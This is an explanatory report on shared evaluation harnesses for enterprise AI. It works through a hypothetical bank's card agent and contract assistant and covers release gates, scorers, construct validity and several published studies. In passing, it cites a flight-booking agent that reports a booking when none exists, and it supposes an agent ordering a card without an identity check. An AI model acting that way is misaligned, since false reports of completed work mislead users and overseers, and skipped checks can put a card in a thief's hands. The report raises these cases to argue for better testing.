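# Reusable evaluation harnesses for enterprise AI: what they standardise and where they fail to capture real deployment behaviour

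## What is a shared evaluation harness?

An evaluation harness is software that runs an AI system on a set of test cases, scores the output and reports the results. Companies use harnesses to decide whether a new version is fit for release and to find out what a change has broken. A shared harness serves many AI products in the same organisation, from customer-service agents to assistants that search internal documents. Most of these products contain a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. An LLM can reply to the same question differently on different runs, and several of the replies may be acceptable, so the usual method of software testing, which checks whether a program returns the right value, only partly applies.

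### Harness, benchmark and scaffold

A benchmark is a set of tasks with reference answers and a rule for counting successes. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and physics, and the usual score is the percentage that a model gets right. A harness is the program that puts the questions to the model, collects the answers, handles dropped connections and adds up the marks. According to *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks define the "what" of evaluation and harnesses provide the "how". The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares benchmarking to an exam. The dataset is the question paper with its answer key, the metric is the grading scale, and the evaluator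 is the teacher who marks. The evaluator is more commonly called a scorer, and it can be any rule, program, model or person that turns an output into a verdict or a number. If we extend the comparison, the harness is something like the exam office, which hands out the papers, gets them marked and files the results.

Many people also use "harness" to mean the agent scaffold, the instructions, tools and control code that developers put around a language model to turn it into an agent. A model on its own answers one prompt and stops, while an agent can look things up, act on what it finds and choose its next step. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of one practitioner's complaint that nobody at a research conference explained the two words in the same way. An evaluation harness sits outside the scaffold. It calls the agent,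 scaffold included, and records what happens. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Everything being evaluated is called the system under test. In a company's product, it comprises the model, the prompts, any document search, the tools and the settings, and changing any of them creates a new system to test.

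Zhao and colleagues recount that researchers first evaluated models with ad hoc scripts that others struggled to reproduce. Benchmark suites such as GLUE, for language understanding, gave research groups common tests, and packages such as HELM and LM Evaluation Harness then gave them common software. In LM Evaluation Harness, a user describes each task in a configuration file that specifies the benchmark, the template that turns a dataset entry into a prompt, and how to extract an answer from the output. According to *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), which describes a ranking of models for Portuguese, the package became a common choice partly because Hugging Face's original Open LLM Leaderboard ran on a modified copy of it.

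These tools were for testing models, but companies release applications. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once a company has connected it to its own data, guardrails and workflows. Attention has therefore moved to whole applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations deploying such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Commercial and open-source platforms such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Braintrust now combine pre-release tests with records of live use. The field has not settled. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", and OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform to shut down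 on 30 November 2026.

### Two products at one bank

A hypothetical bank has two AI products. The card agent chats with customers whose cards are lost, stolen or damaged. It has tools to check a customer's identity, look up an account, block a card, order a replacement and send a confirmation. The contract assistant answers bank staff's questions about supplier agreements. It searches an archive of contracts, passes the relevant passages to a language model and returns an answer that cites the clause, but it cannot change anything in any system.

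The worst errors of the card agent and the contract assistant have little in common. If the card agent reissues a card to the wrong person, a thief may get a working card. If the contract assistant misreads a notice period, the bank may be tied to a supplier for another year, and may not notice the mistake until the deadline has passed.

### From test case to release gate

The simplest kind of test case has an input and one right answer. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" or "Other". A person has labelled each ticket beforehand, and the scorer checks whether the model's output matches the label exactly. The report on a run of three tickets shows that all three passed.

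A case for the card agent needs more than a label because the agent takes actions. Suppose a customer has left a card in a taxi and wants a new one. The case contains the customer's first message, a few facts about the customer, a small test database with one active card and a postal address, and the criteria for a pass. The harness starts from a clean copy of the database and sends the message to the agent. A second language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions from the stored facts. The agent calls its tools, and the harness records every message and tool call until the conversation ends.

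The scorers then grade the attempt. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of the attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. For the card agent, a few lines of code can check the outcome by confirming that the old card is blocked and that exactly one replacement is on its way to the address on file. More code can check in the transcript that the agent verified the customer's identity before ordering the replacement. Anthropic generally advises against grading the exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. Here, though, the bank requires the identity check to come first, so the scorers need to check that sequence as well as the outcome.

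An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs against written criteria, assesses whether the agent explained clearly when the new card would arrive. The judge's scores also need checking. *Eval-driven development*, an account of practice at the travel company Airbnb by Girme, Miller and colleagues, describes a lightly fictionalised case in which a judge assessed whether answers about support policies were faithful to the source documents. The judge at first agreed with a human expert only 78% of the time because it marked down accurate paraphrases. Clearer criteria and some worked examples raised agreement to 88%.

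The contract assistant's cases look different, but the same harness can run them. In one case, the question might be how much notice the bank must give to end a cleaning contract, and the agreed answer would be "90 days" with the clause number. Code can check the clause number, and a judge can decide whether the rest of the reply follows from the contract. Scoring the search step separately is also useful because, as IMDA points out, an application can give the correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents.

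Each product's cases form its evaluation suite, which usually has a golden set at its core. A golden set is a curated, versioned set of inputs with agreed answers or pass criteria. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) describes people who know the work and technical staff building one together by going through the workflow step by step and matching dozens of example inputs to the outputs they want. Usage of this term varies too, and Airbnb's golden set consists of 50 to 100 example outputs, including bad ones, which people have labelled so that engineers can check a judge against them.

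The harness combines individual verdicts into a score. The bank may require a conversation to pass every check, or it may weight the checks and set a threshold for the total. Because the agent's behaviour varies, the harness runs each case several times. If the card agent's suite has 200 cases, each run five times, and 940 of the 1,000 attempts pass, the aggregate score is 94%.

A release gate sets the minimum that number must reach before a new version is released. With a gate at 95%, the new version is held back and the old one keeps serving customers. Langfuse's *How to build an LLM evaluation strategy* recommends building the gate into the automated release pipeline, so that a fall in quality "fails the build the same way a broken unit test does". Each organisation chooses its own threshold. IMDA likens the threshold to a pass mark and rejects a universal one, because a tool for medical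 diagnosis needs a different level of accuracy from one that handles general customer enquiries. Girme and colleagues advise teams to define their gates at the outset and to appoint one person to make the final decision on what counts as good behaviour.

### Why run both through one harness

The most obvious reason to share a harness is cost. Calling a model, running hundreds of cases in parallel, recovering from errors, storing transcripts and drawing charts are the same jobs for the card agent and the contract assistant, so the bank gains nothing by paying two teams to program them. At Airbnb, an infrastructure team provides tools and shared lessons, while each product team may have its own criteria and process. Anthropic tried several arrangements for its own products and found that a dedicated team for the core infrastructure worked best, with product teams and subject experts writing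 most of the test cases.

A shared harness also makes scores easier to compare, at least between versions of the same product, because it makes it easier to keep the scoring rules the same. If the bank scores last month's card agent with one set of rules and this month's with another, the difference between the two scores may come from the rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten governments and government bodies, says that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same across a comparison. It allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do.

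A shared harness also produces the same kind of record for every system. Under the same guidance, evaluators should keep the model version and provider, the exact code version, the prompt templates, and the generation and scoring settings alongside the logs, because the result may otherwise be impossible to interpret or repeat. An auditor asking why the bank released a certain version of the card agent in spring can then find the records in the same place and format as those for the contract assistant.

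A shared harness also helps catch regressions, where something that used to work stops working after a change. If both of the bank's products depend on the same supplier's model, one harness can rerun both suites the day the supplier replaces it. Anthropic recommends a separate regression suite of tasks that the agent already handles, with a pass rate close to 100%, so that any drop suggests something has broken. It also writes that teams with good tests can move to a new model in days while others need weeks. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells models and gives no measurements for the claim.

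### Offline and online evaluation

The tests described so far are all offline evaluation, meaning that the harness tests the system on stored or constructed inputs and no real customer is waiting for the reply. The bank can repeat an offline test after every change and try dangerous situations, such as a thief who knows the customer's date of birth, without risk to anyone. A test on last month's real conversations is still offline if the new replies go only to the harness.

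Online evaluation measures the system in live use. It includes monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, in which two versions serve different groups of users at the same time. In Girme and colleagues' walkthrough, the team takes 5% of live traffic every day, with identifying details removed, and runs the same kinds of programmed checks and judges on it. People review the flagged outputs, and new kinds of failure become test cases. Most harnesses give little help with online evaluation; only four of the 57 that Zhao and colleagues surveyed can sample production traffic.

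Offline tests can create false confidence when they do not resemble real use, according to Anthropic's comparison of methods. Monitoring shows real use, but it reveals problems only after they have reached a customer, and live conversations have no reference answers to check against. For example, the bank's log will show that the card agent ordered a replacement, but it may not show whether the person who asked was the cardholder.

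### From intended to observed behaviour

The bank ultimately cares whether the card agent does what the bank wants when customers use it. The path from intention to result has four stages. The intended behaviour is what the organisation wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The written specification is the part of this that someone has put into policies, instructions and pass criteria. The tested behaviour is what the system does on the cases in its test suite, and the observed behaviour is what it does in production, as far as anyone records it.

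Most of this chain is older than enterprise harnesses. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes what a designer wants, the objective the designer specifies so the system can learn the task, and what the system does. Analytics India Magazine reported that DeepMind researchers used a similar scheme of "wishes", "blueprint" and "behaviour". A company with a release gate has one more stage to consider, because it decides based on test results, before it has seen the new version in use.

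Writing the tests can itself repair some of the damage at the start of the chain. Two engineers who read the same specification may come away with different ideas about unusual cases, as Anthropic observes, and a test case forces them to choose. Should the card agent block a card at once if the customer thinks it is probably at a friend's house? Somebody has to decide before the case can have a pass criterion. But this works only for the situations that occur to somebody, and the card agent can lose something at every link:

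- **From intention to specification:** the bank wants no card to reach a thief, but the specification says only that the agent must verify identity, and a thief with the customer's date of birth can pass that check.
- **From specification to test:** the specification covers every request for a new card, but all the test customers still live at the address on file, so no test shows what the agent does when someone asks it to send the card elsewhere.
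- **From test to production:** the agent passes every case with a test identity service that always responds, but on a busy evening the real service times out and the agent orders the card without the check.

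## What does a shared harness standardise, and what must each use case supply?

The bank can run the card agent and the contract assistant through one harness even though their test cases have almost nothing in common. The people responsible for each product still have to decide what to test, what counts as a pass and how much harm each kind of error would do.

Zhao and colleagues studied 57 harnesses and divided a test run into five consecutive stages: provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting. Two of the researchers separately read the documentation for all 57, ran components where it was unclear, and grouped the steps. The last few harnesses added no new kind of step, which suggests that the list is fairly complete, at least for public software.

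### The five stages at the bank

In the provisioning stage, someone installs the harness and gives it access to models and data. The bank can do most of this once for all its products, with a shared installation, credential store and system for reserving computing time. But each product needs its own test environment. The card agent needs a test copy of the card database and a stand-in for the identity service. The contract assistant needs a fixed copy of the contract archive, because an answer that was right in March may be wrong after a supplier signs an amendment.

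Specification covers what to test, which inputs to use and how to judge the outputs. A developer connects a product by writing an adapter, a small piece of code that turns a test case into a call to the product and puts the reply into a common format. This format, or schema, can have the same basic fields for every product: an identifier, an input, a reference answer and an output. The product team fills them in. The card agent's cases also need fields for the state of the database before and after the conversation.

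A faulty adapter can greatly change a model's score. Zhao and colleagues cite a bug report about LM Evaluation Harness in which Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a set of trivia questions when one software package ran the model and 0.070 when another did. The two packages used incompatible settings for handling text and generating answers, so anyone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the model.

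The harness can run cases in parallel, enforce time limits and store transcripts in the same way for both products. However, a shared rule for retrying requests after a dropped connection could cause errors. Repeating a question to the contract assistant is harmless, but if the harness repeats a request that has already led to a card order, the database may end up with two replacement cards, and the card agent would fail the test because of the retry.

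For assessment, the bank can require every scorer to use the same interface, which takes a case and a record of the attempt and returns a verdict with a reason. Some scorers can be reused unchanged. In the fictionalised walkthrough by Girme and colleagues, a team reads 100 answers from a prototype and finds that 15 invent policy details, eight are too long, five refuse valid questions and three contain broken JSON (a format for structured data). The same few lines of code can catch broken JSON in any product. But a scorer needs the real policy to catch an invented one, and the right length limit depends on the reader. Even with identical instructions, a judge may measure different things in two products.

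Reporting turns the verdicts into charts, comparisons and alerts. The release gate follows, and use cases can also share its logic, including the record of who approved any exception. The minimum scores for release depend on how serious errors are in each use case. A single card sent out without an identity check may be enough to stop a release, whereas a clumsily worded contract answer that cites the right clause probably is not.

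The bank's configuration might look like this:

| Stage | Common to both products | Card agent | Contract assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | Installation, credentials, computing time | Test card database, stand-in identity service | Fixed copy of the contract archive and its search index |
| Specification | Basic schema, adapter interface, version numbers for test suites | Customer's first message and facts, database before and after | Question, agreed answer, clause number, contract version |
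| Execution | Parallel runs, time limits, transcripts | Conversation with a simulated customer, clean database for each attempt | One question and one answer, log of the passages found |
| Assessment | Scorer interface, calculation of totals | Right card blocked, one replacement ordered, identity checked first, delivery time explained | Correct clause, answer supported by the contract, relevant passages found |
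| Reporting | Run record, comparison with the last version, alerts | Results for lost, stolen and damaged cards | Results by type of contract, with errors about deadlines listed separately |
| Release gate | Comparison with minimums, record of exceptions | 95% overall, and no card ordered without an identity check | Separate minimums for deadlines and for other questions |

### What public harnesses can do

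The bank would find it easier to get software for the contract assistant than for the card agent. Zhao and colleagues recorded which functions each of the 57 harnesses supports, and far fewer of them support tests that involve more than stored questions with reference answers.

| Function | Share of the 57 harnesses |
|---|---|
| Load stored test datasets | 91.2% |
| Score with fixed rules or formulas | 89.5% |
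| Set up a model as judge | 61.4% |
| Evaluate interactive agents | 28.1% |
| Quantify the uncertainty of a score | 22.8% |
| Raise an alert when results get worse | 8.8% |
| Sample production traffic | 7.0% |

The figure for interactive agents probably overstates how well the field serves the bank. The 57 harnesses cover many kinds of machine learning, and "interactive agents" here includes robot controllers and game-playing systems as well as language models that use tools. The low figure for alerts is surprising, since catching regressions is one of the main reasons to have a harness. Without alerts, a team has to remember to compare reports by eye.

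Zhao and colleagues also grouped the harnesses by shared functions. The largest group, 40.4% of the harnesses, is benchmark suites that run models through published tests and produce leaderboard scores. Another 21.1% are small libraries that compute a single kind of metric and never call a remote model. Task-specific probes, also 21.1%, test one capability, such as retrieving documents or writing correct code. The remaining 17.5% are full-stack platforms, which can combine stored tests, agent traces, LLM judges and production monitoring. Only these platforms come close to what the bank needs, and on average they support about 70% of the functions listed in the study. The bank would still have to check whether a particular product has the functions the card agent requires.

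To find out where harnesses cause trouble, the same team collected 19,638 GitHub issues, which are bug reports, feature requests and questions from users. Two authors labelled a random sample of 377 by hand for stage and cause. A classifier built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the rest, after matching the agreed human labels in 94.2% of cases for stage and 89.3% for cause. Of all the issues, 16,560 concerned evaluation work.

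The specification stage accounted for 41.4% of these issues. In that stage the harness connects to models, datasets and judges that other people maintain, and it breaks when they change. Among the issues with preparing inputs, 76.4% concerned loading stored benchmark data. Among those with preparing models, 48.5% concerned remote services, such as failed logins and request limits. The most common causes overall were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing data checks (17.2%). Adding a third product to the bank's harness will therefore take real work even if the first two run smoothly, because every new product brings new connections.

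Errors in calculating scores caused only 8.3% of the issues, but they can be hard to notice because a wrong score often looks like any other score. One bug in LM Evaluation Harness gave a Llama model nearly perfect results on a series of summarisation tasks, and it was discovered only when a user compared them with published figures. Full-stack platforms had about 435 issues each, compared with about 116 for each single-metric library, but the platforms have more parts that can fail and may have more users reporting problems.

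The study covers recently active public repositories with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so it reveals little about systems that companies build for themselves, which may well have better support for agents and live traffic. It also counts issues without weighing their severity. People who give up during installation never report scoring problems, so the share of issues at each stage does not show which stage is hardest.

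### A common pipeline at KPN

Retolaza Ardanaz's student thesis, *Scalable Oversight* (2026), describes a five-layer internal evaluation pipeline for the Dutch telecoms company KPN. Adapters extract records from each application, and a common schema gives every record the same fields. A versioned configuration holds the thresholds and scorer settings. An execution layer runs the tests, and an output layer exports scores, logs and cases for people to review.

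The design's most useful idea is its limit on what an adapter may do. An adapter may extract, rename and group data and note where the data came from, but it may not change the meaning of a score, the thresholds or the structure of the report. Without this limit, a team in a hurry could make its own test easier in code that nobody outside the team reads.

KPN could feed the pipeline from a code repository or from a workflow in Dataiku, a platform where users can prepare data and start runs through a visual interface. Both routes served the same use case, summarising customer calls, and the user trial of the Dataiku route involved one researcher. The thesis is good evidence that two kinds of software can feed one pipeline, but whether a second use case would fit as easily remains untested.

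Even for call summaries, the shared pipeline did not settle the hardest decision, which was how to separate good summaries from bad ones. In a human review of the 45 test summaries, 12 passed, 20 failed and 13 were left undecided. Retolaza Ardanaz tried two published measures of factual accuracy, but neither had a threshold that would catch at least 80% of the bad summaries and reject at most 25% of the good ones. QAFactEval, which turns the claims in a summary into questions and compares the answers with those in the transcript, caught 16 of the 20 bad summaries at its best threshold but also rejected seven of the 12 good ones. The other measure, UIEFID, caught none of the bad summaries. The final rule passed a few summaries automatically, failed none and sent the rest to a person.

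The ready-made scores in OpenLayer, the evaluation platform that KPN used, were not much help either. One of them, a score for the correctness of answers, had a Cohen's kappa of 1.00 on 100 cases built from public data but 0.29 on KPN's own summaries. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two tests differed in more than their data, and only 32 of KPN's summaries had a clear verdict, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A proxy version of QAFactEval also reached a kappa of 0.93 on the same 32 summaries, which is hard to reconcile with the poor threshold above. The thesis's practical advice still holds despite these doubts. Another team can reuse the procedure for setting a threshold, but it has to set its own threshold on its own cases.

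The common schema also dropped information needed to evaluate KPN's summaries. Reviewers judged a summary by whether it preserved particular facts, such as why the customer had called, what follow-up the two sides had agreed and how the matter ended. The original test table had separate fields for these facts. The export to OpenLayer kept only the transcript, one reference summary and the generated summary, so the platform could no longer check the facts one by one. Retolaza Ardanaz proposes carrying the missing fields through the adapter. The bank would have the same problem if its schema had fields for a question and an answer but not for the state of a database.

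### One control layer over many tools

EvalHub is an open-source system from the enterprise software company Red Hat. Whereas the KPN pipeline brings data from different applications into one format, EvalHub leaves existing evaluation tools as they are and puts a single control layer on top of them. A user sends one request, and EvalHub passes the work to the right tools, runs them in parallel and combines the results, according to a May 2026 post by Red Hat's William Caban Babilonia and Rui Vieira. EvalHub comes with tools such as LM Evaluation Harness with 167 benchmarks, Garak for security and safety attacks, and GuideLLM for speed. To add another tool, a developer writes an adapter with a single required function.

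EvalHub defines what to test in a collection, a named and versioned set of benchmarks with a weight for each. In the post's example, a healthcare collection combines tests of clinical reasoning, safety probes and checks on whether answers follow from retrieved documents. A hospital group could maintain such a collection centrally and apply it to every model it considers buying. EvalHub also stores the configuration of each run, which matters because, according to the post, a benchmark score may differ between types of processor.

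This would solve only part of the bank's problem. The request shown in the post contains a model's address and a collection's name, which is enough to compare two language models but not to test whether the card agent blocks the right card. To test that, the bank would have to connect its own test suite, with its simulated customers and test database, as a further tool. The bank should also set the weights carefully and check the result EvalHub reports for each benchmark as well as the weighted total, because a high score for clear writing could offset a low one on identity checks in the total.

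### Who writes the tests

The large companies that have described their practice divide the work in much the same way. According to *AI Evals for Cross-Functional Teams* (Paranjape and Chitlur Haridas, 2026), engineers at the delivery company DoorDash provide the platform, with stable interfaces, traces, datasets and judges, while people who know the product define good quality and label examples by that definition. These labels become golden sets, which serve to calibrate the judges. The two speakers work at DoorDash, so their account is first-hand, but they have an interest in presenting the system well.

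Uber's platform team also drafts some of the tests. ZenML's *Building an Evaluation-First Culture for Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), a summary of a talk about Uber's system, explains that the platform records every agent's behaviour from the first day of development. It then generates a starter set of evaluations from the agent's documentation and known failure modes, and sends them to the developers over Slack. The team had noticed that developers put off writing tests until after launch, which it attributed to the effort involved rather than a lack of interest. Another summary, in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, lists outdated datasets and tools made only for engineers among the obstacles, and reports that conversation designers now update the evaluators every week.

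Generated tests are a sensible start, but they can be no better than the documents they are generated from. If the card agent's documentation requires only that it verify identity, a generated test will probably check that and miss the case of a thief who knows the customer's date of birth. Someone who has dealt with card fraud has to add that case.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who evaluate LLM products, reports that most teams are still moving from informal testing to reusable frameworks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, IBM and elsewhere, combines 20 case studies with a survey of practitioners on 86 deployed systems. It found that 74% of production agents depend mainly on human evaluation. A shared harness for teams that rely on human evaluation needs to record each human verdict with the reviewer's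 name and the instructions that applied at the time, or it will miss most of the evidence those teams use.

### One harness or one per team

The main argument for a single harness is that evaluation becomes disorganised without one. According to Red Hat, people in the same company run different tools and keep their results in different places. They skip runs under deadline pressure, cannot compare versions because the formats do not match, and have no record of what was in the last test except one engineer's notebook. Red Hat sells a remedy and gives no measurements, but its description is believable and consistent with Uber's experience of postponed tests.

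Google also argues in *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* that if a company scores its agent the same way before and after launch, a fall in the score points to a problem with the agent, not the measurement. Using the same scorer does rule out a change in the scoring, but the customers may have changed. If a data breach leads thousands of worried people to contact the bank in one week, the card agent's score may fall even though the agent has not changed.

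Separate harnesses limit the damage from a scoring bug. A bug in a shared scorer affects every product at once, and nobody has a second result to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which LM Evaluation Harness assumed that certain answers would always appear in fixed positions. On a dataset with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without an error message. Teams with their own harness can also add missing features immediately, while users of a shared one have to wait for its maintainers. The large share of issues about missing features suggests that such waits are common.

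Those who favour one harness can reply that separate teams would make many of the same mistakes, with fewer people to notice them, and that a shared bug needs fixing only once. They can also get a second opinion with less work than separate harnesses would take. Zhao and colleagues recommend running two independent implementations of a metric against each other before release, and the bank could do this for the few scorers that can block a release, such as the check on identity verification.

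The shared harness therefore seems the better default for a company with several products, provided teams can add their own fields and scorers without asking permission. If a product does not fit the schema even with those additions, such as a voice service where timing and background noise matter, the team may do better with its own software for execution and scoring. The team can still send the results to the common run record, so that an auditor finds them in the usual place.

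### A common method with local content

An organisation can also standardise how its teams design tests, whatever software they use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building a test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assessment to suit the organisation's own objectives. The method is meant to work for everything from statistical models to agents. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

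*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation decides what it wants to learn, chooses what to measure and how, carries out the measurements, and works out what the results mean for its decision. NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

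The bank's two teams could follow the same four stages and end up with very different assessments. The card team might start with the aim that no card should reach a thief, choose to measure resistance to impersonation, and plan simulated calls from fraudsters. The contract team might start with the aim of never missing a cancellation deadline, and have lawyers check the assistant's answers on a sample of old contracts. The harness could run the simulated calls and store the lawyers' verdicts, but each team would have to judge for itself whether it was testing the right things.

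Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, welcomes the draft's lack of a standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. The draft itself warns that a measure can stop being useful once people treat it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Marks still expects auditors and executives to push for a uniform checklist. He suggests that they ask what the team was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it did not test.

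The bank could require every team to submit written answers to those questions with its test suite. This would make the assessments easier to review, but not equally strict. A contract team in a hurry to launch could still complete all four stages using 30 easy contracts and a low pass mark. The bank needs someone outside the team who knows something about supplier agreements and can review the 30 contracts and reject them if they are too easy.

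## Do the same tests and scores mean the same thing in every use case?

A reviewer can make the contract assistant's test harder by rejecting the 30 easy contracts, but a hard test can still measure the wrong thing. A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. That quality, such as helpfulness, is called the construct, and nobody can observe it directly. *Results-Actionability Gap* separates the construct from the measurement, which turns it into data, and from the criterion, which sets how good is good enough. A team that wants a helpful assistant could count the tasks that users complete, ask users how satisfied they are, or have experts rate the replies, and these measurements may well give different results.

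A shared harness measures every product with the same code. If the card agent and the contract assistant both score 92% for helpfulness, they still may not be equally helpful, and the score may not reflect helpfulness in either of them.

### Four common scorers at the bank

At the bank, a reply can score high on faithfulness, relevance, helpfulness or task completion and still do harm, and the harm differs between the two products.

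| Scorer | What it checks | Card agent: high score, bad result | Contract assistant: high score, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The reply's claims follow from its sources | The agent accurately reports the details of the wrong customer's account | The reply matches a contract that an amendment has changed |
| Relevance | The reply addresses the question | The agent explains how to order a new card while the stolen one stays active | The reply gives a notice period, but for a supplier with a similar name |
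| Helpfulness | The user gets what they asked for | The agent sends a card to the address a thief supplies | The reply gives a firm date where the contract is ambiguous |
| Task completion | The system finishes the job | The agent orders the right card without checking identity | The assistant answers every question, including those the archive cannot settle |

The outdated contract is the hardest of these to notice. Suppose an amendment has raised the notice the bank must give to end its cleaning contract from 90 days to 120, but nobody has added the amendment to the archive. With 130 days left before renewal, an employee asks how much notice the bank must give. The assistant answers 90 days and cites the clause. The employee waits a month and misses the deadline, so the bank pays for another year. The reply still gets full marks for faithfulness, because every claim in it is in the retrieved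 document, and it addresses the question.

The golden set may not catch the error either. If the harness's fixed copy of the archive also lacks the amendment, the agreed answer is still "90 days". To detect the failure, a scorer needs information from outside the archive, such as the purchasing department's list of signed amendments. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) makes the general point that a reply can be grounded in a source and still be wrong because the source is wrong, or be correct without support in the sources supplied.

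Accuracy scores can also miss breaches of an organisation's own rules. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) gave 13 language models 600 business queries, with relevant documents and instructions for one of five support roles. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered 86% of the queries correctly, but GPT-4.1 mini broke instructions 1,077 times, compared with 731 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge, which may have helped its result.

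The accuracy score in this study also has a validity problem. Tripathi and colleagues define a correct reply as one that is accurate and follows all instructions. By that definition, all of GPT-4.1 mini's violations would have to fall within the 14% of replies that were not correct, an average of almost 13 violations per incorrect reply. The judge probably did not apply the instruction-following requirement, so the score measured only accuracy.

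### One prompt change, three test suites

Commey's experiment shows how a total score can hide a decline in performance on one kind of task. The harness had three suites of 30 cases each. In the extraction suite, a model had to return details, such as those on an invoice, in strict JSON. In the document suite, it had to answer questions from supplied text and cite the source. The instruction suite tested word counts, output formats and refusals. A case passed only if the output passed every programmed check.

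Commey ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with five versions of the prompt. The first was a minimal baseline. The second added a short wrapper about following instructions, which changed little. The third appended generic rules to the user's prompt, and the fourth used a full "improved" system prompt. The fifth added general guidance that explicitly preserved each task's own format and source rules.

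| Model and suite (cases passed out of 30) | Baseline | Generic rules | Full improved prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

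With the generic rules, Qwen's document score fell from 26 to 9 while its extraction score rose from 4 to 22. Its total across the three suites went from 50 to 48 passes out of 90, which a team might read as no real change. The total was even more misleading for the full improved prompt, which raised it from 50 to 65 although the document score dropped by ten cases. Anyone looking only at the total would release that prompt. A drop in one model's score also doesn't mean the other's will drop, since the generic rules slightly improved Llama 3's document score.

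The size of these effects is probably a poor guide to how a commercial product would behave. The extraction scores rose so much partly because the minimal prompt often produced JSON with extra text around it, which the strict check rejected. The document suite looked for citation markers and expected words, so a sound answer in the wrong format could fail. Qwen's score on that suite fell from 90.7% to 51.2% when measured by individual checks instead of whole cases. Commey wrote the prompts, cases and checks, generated many of the cases from templates, and ran each case once per prompt. Both models are also far weaker than those companies can buy in late 2026. Still, the experiment shows that a plausible improvement can help one task and harm another. If the bank puts a common set of instructions into both products, it should run both suites and gate each one separately.

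### When a score does not show what to change

Commey knew the prompt had caused the document score to fall, because nothing else had changed. Product teams seldom know why a score has fallen. *Results-Actionability Gap* reports interviews with 19 practitioners, held between February and May 2025. The participants included engineers, data scientists, designers, researchers and marketing staff, in fields such as healthcare, law, education and business software. Most built products on other companies' models.

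Seventeen of the participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts and 13 tried automated tests. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system and forms an impression. These checks could be systematic. One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and recorded a mark out of ten for whether each line sounded like the character in a large spreadsheet. Only three participants actively used LLM judges, and none ran comprehensive benchmark suites such as MMLU to evaluate their products.

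Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. Some results were too vague. When one tester found a training chatbot patronising, the team accepted the criticism but could not tell whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes. A low score might come from the prompt, the model, the document search, the settings or some combination, and one participant said they had to develop a separate set of tests to find the cause.

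Another participant asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, and whether they would withdraw it for bad scores, but nobody answered. The same participant said the team had chosen groundedness because people objected to it least. A measure chosen that way may have little to do with what users need.

The interviewers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, so 17 out of 19 is not an estimate for the whole industry. Tools have improved since early 2025, but the underlying difficulty remains because several components still produce one output. The bank can reduce this difficulty by scoring the contract search separately from the answer and changing one component at a time. It can also write down, before the first run, who will act on a low score and what they will do.

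### From a loose request to a test case

Someone also has to turn a business need into something a test can measure. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe doing this with seven companies. The work produced 94 tasks in six fields, from procurement to clinical trials.

The researchers first chose partner companies with real tasks and experts willing to help. They then spent about a month with each company, watching its workflow, agreeing on which part to test and building reference answers with its experts. Next, the companies put each task into a standard package with a written request, input files and a scoring script. Finally, the researchers and companies ran leading agents on the tasks and revised the scoring, usually three or four times.

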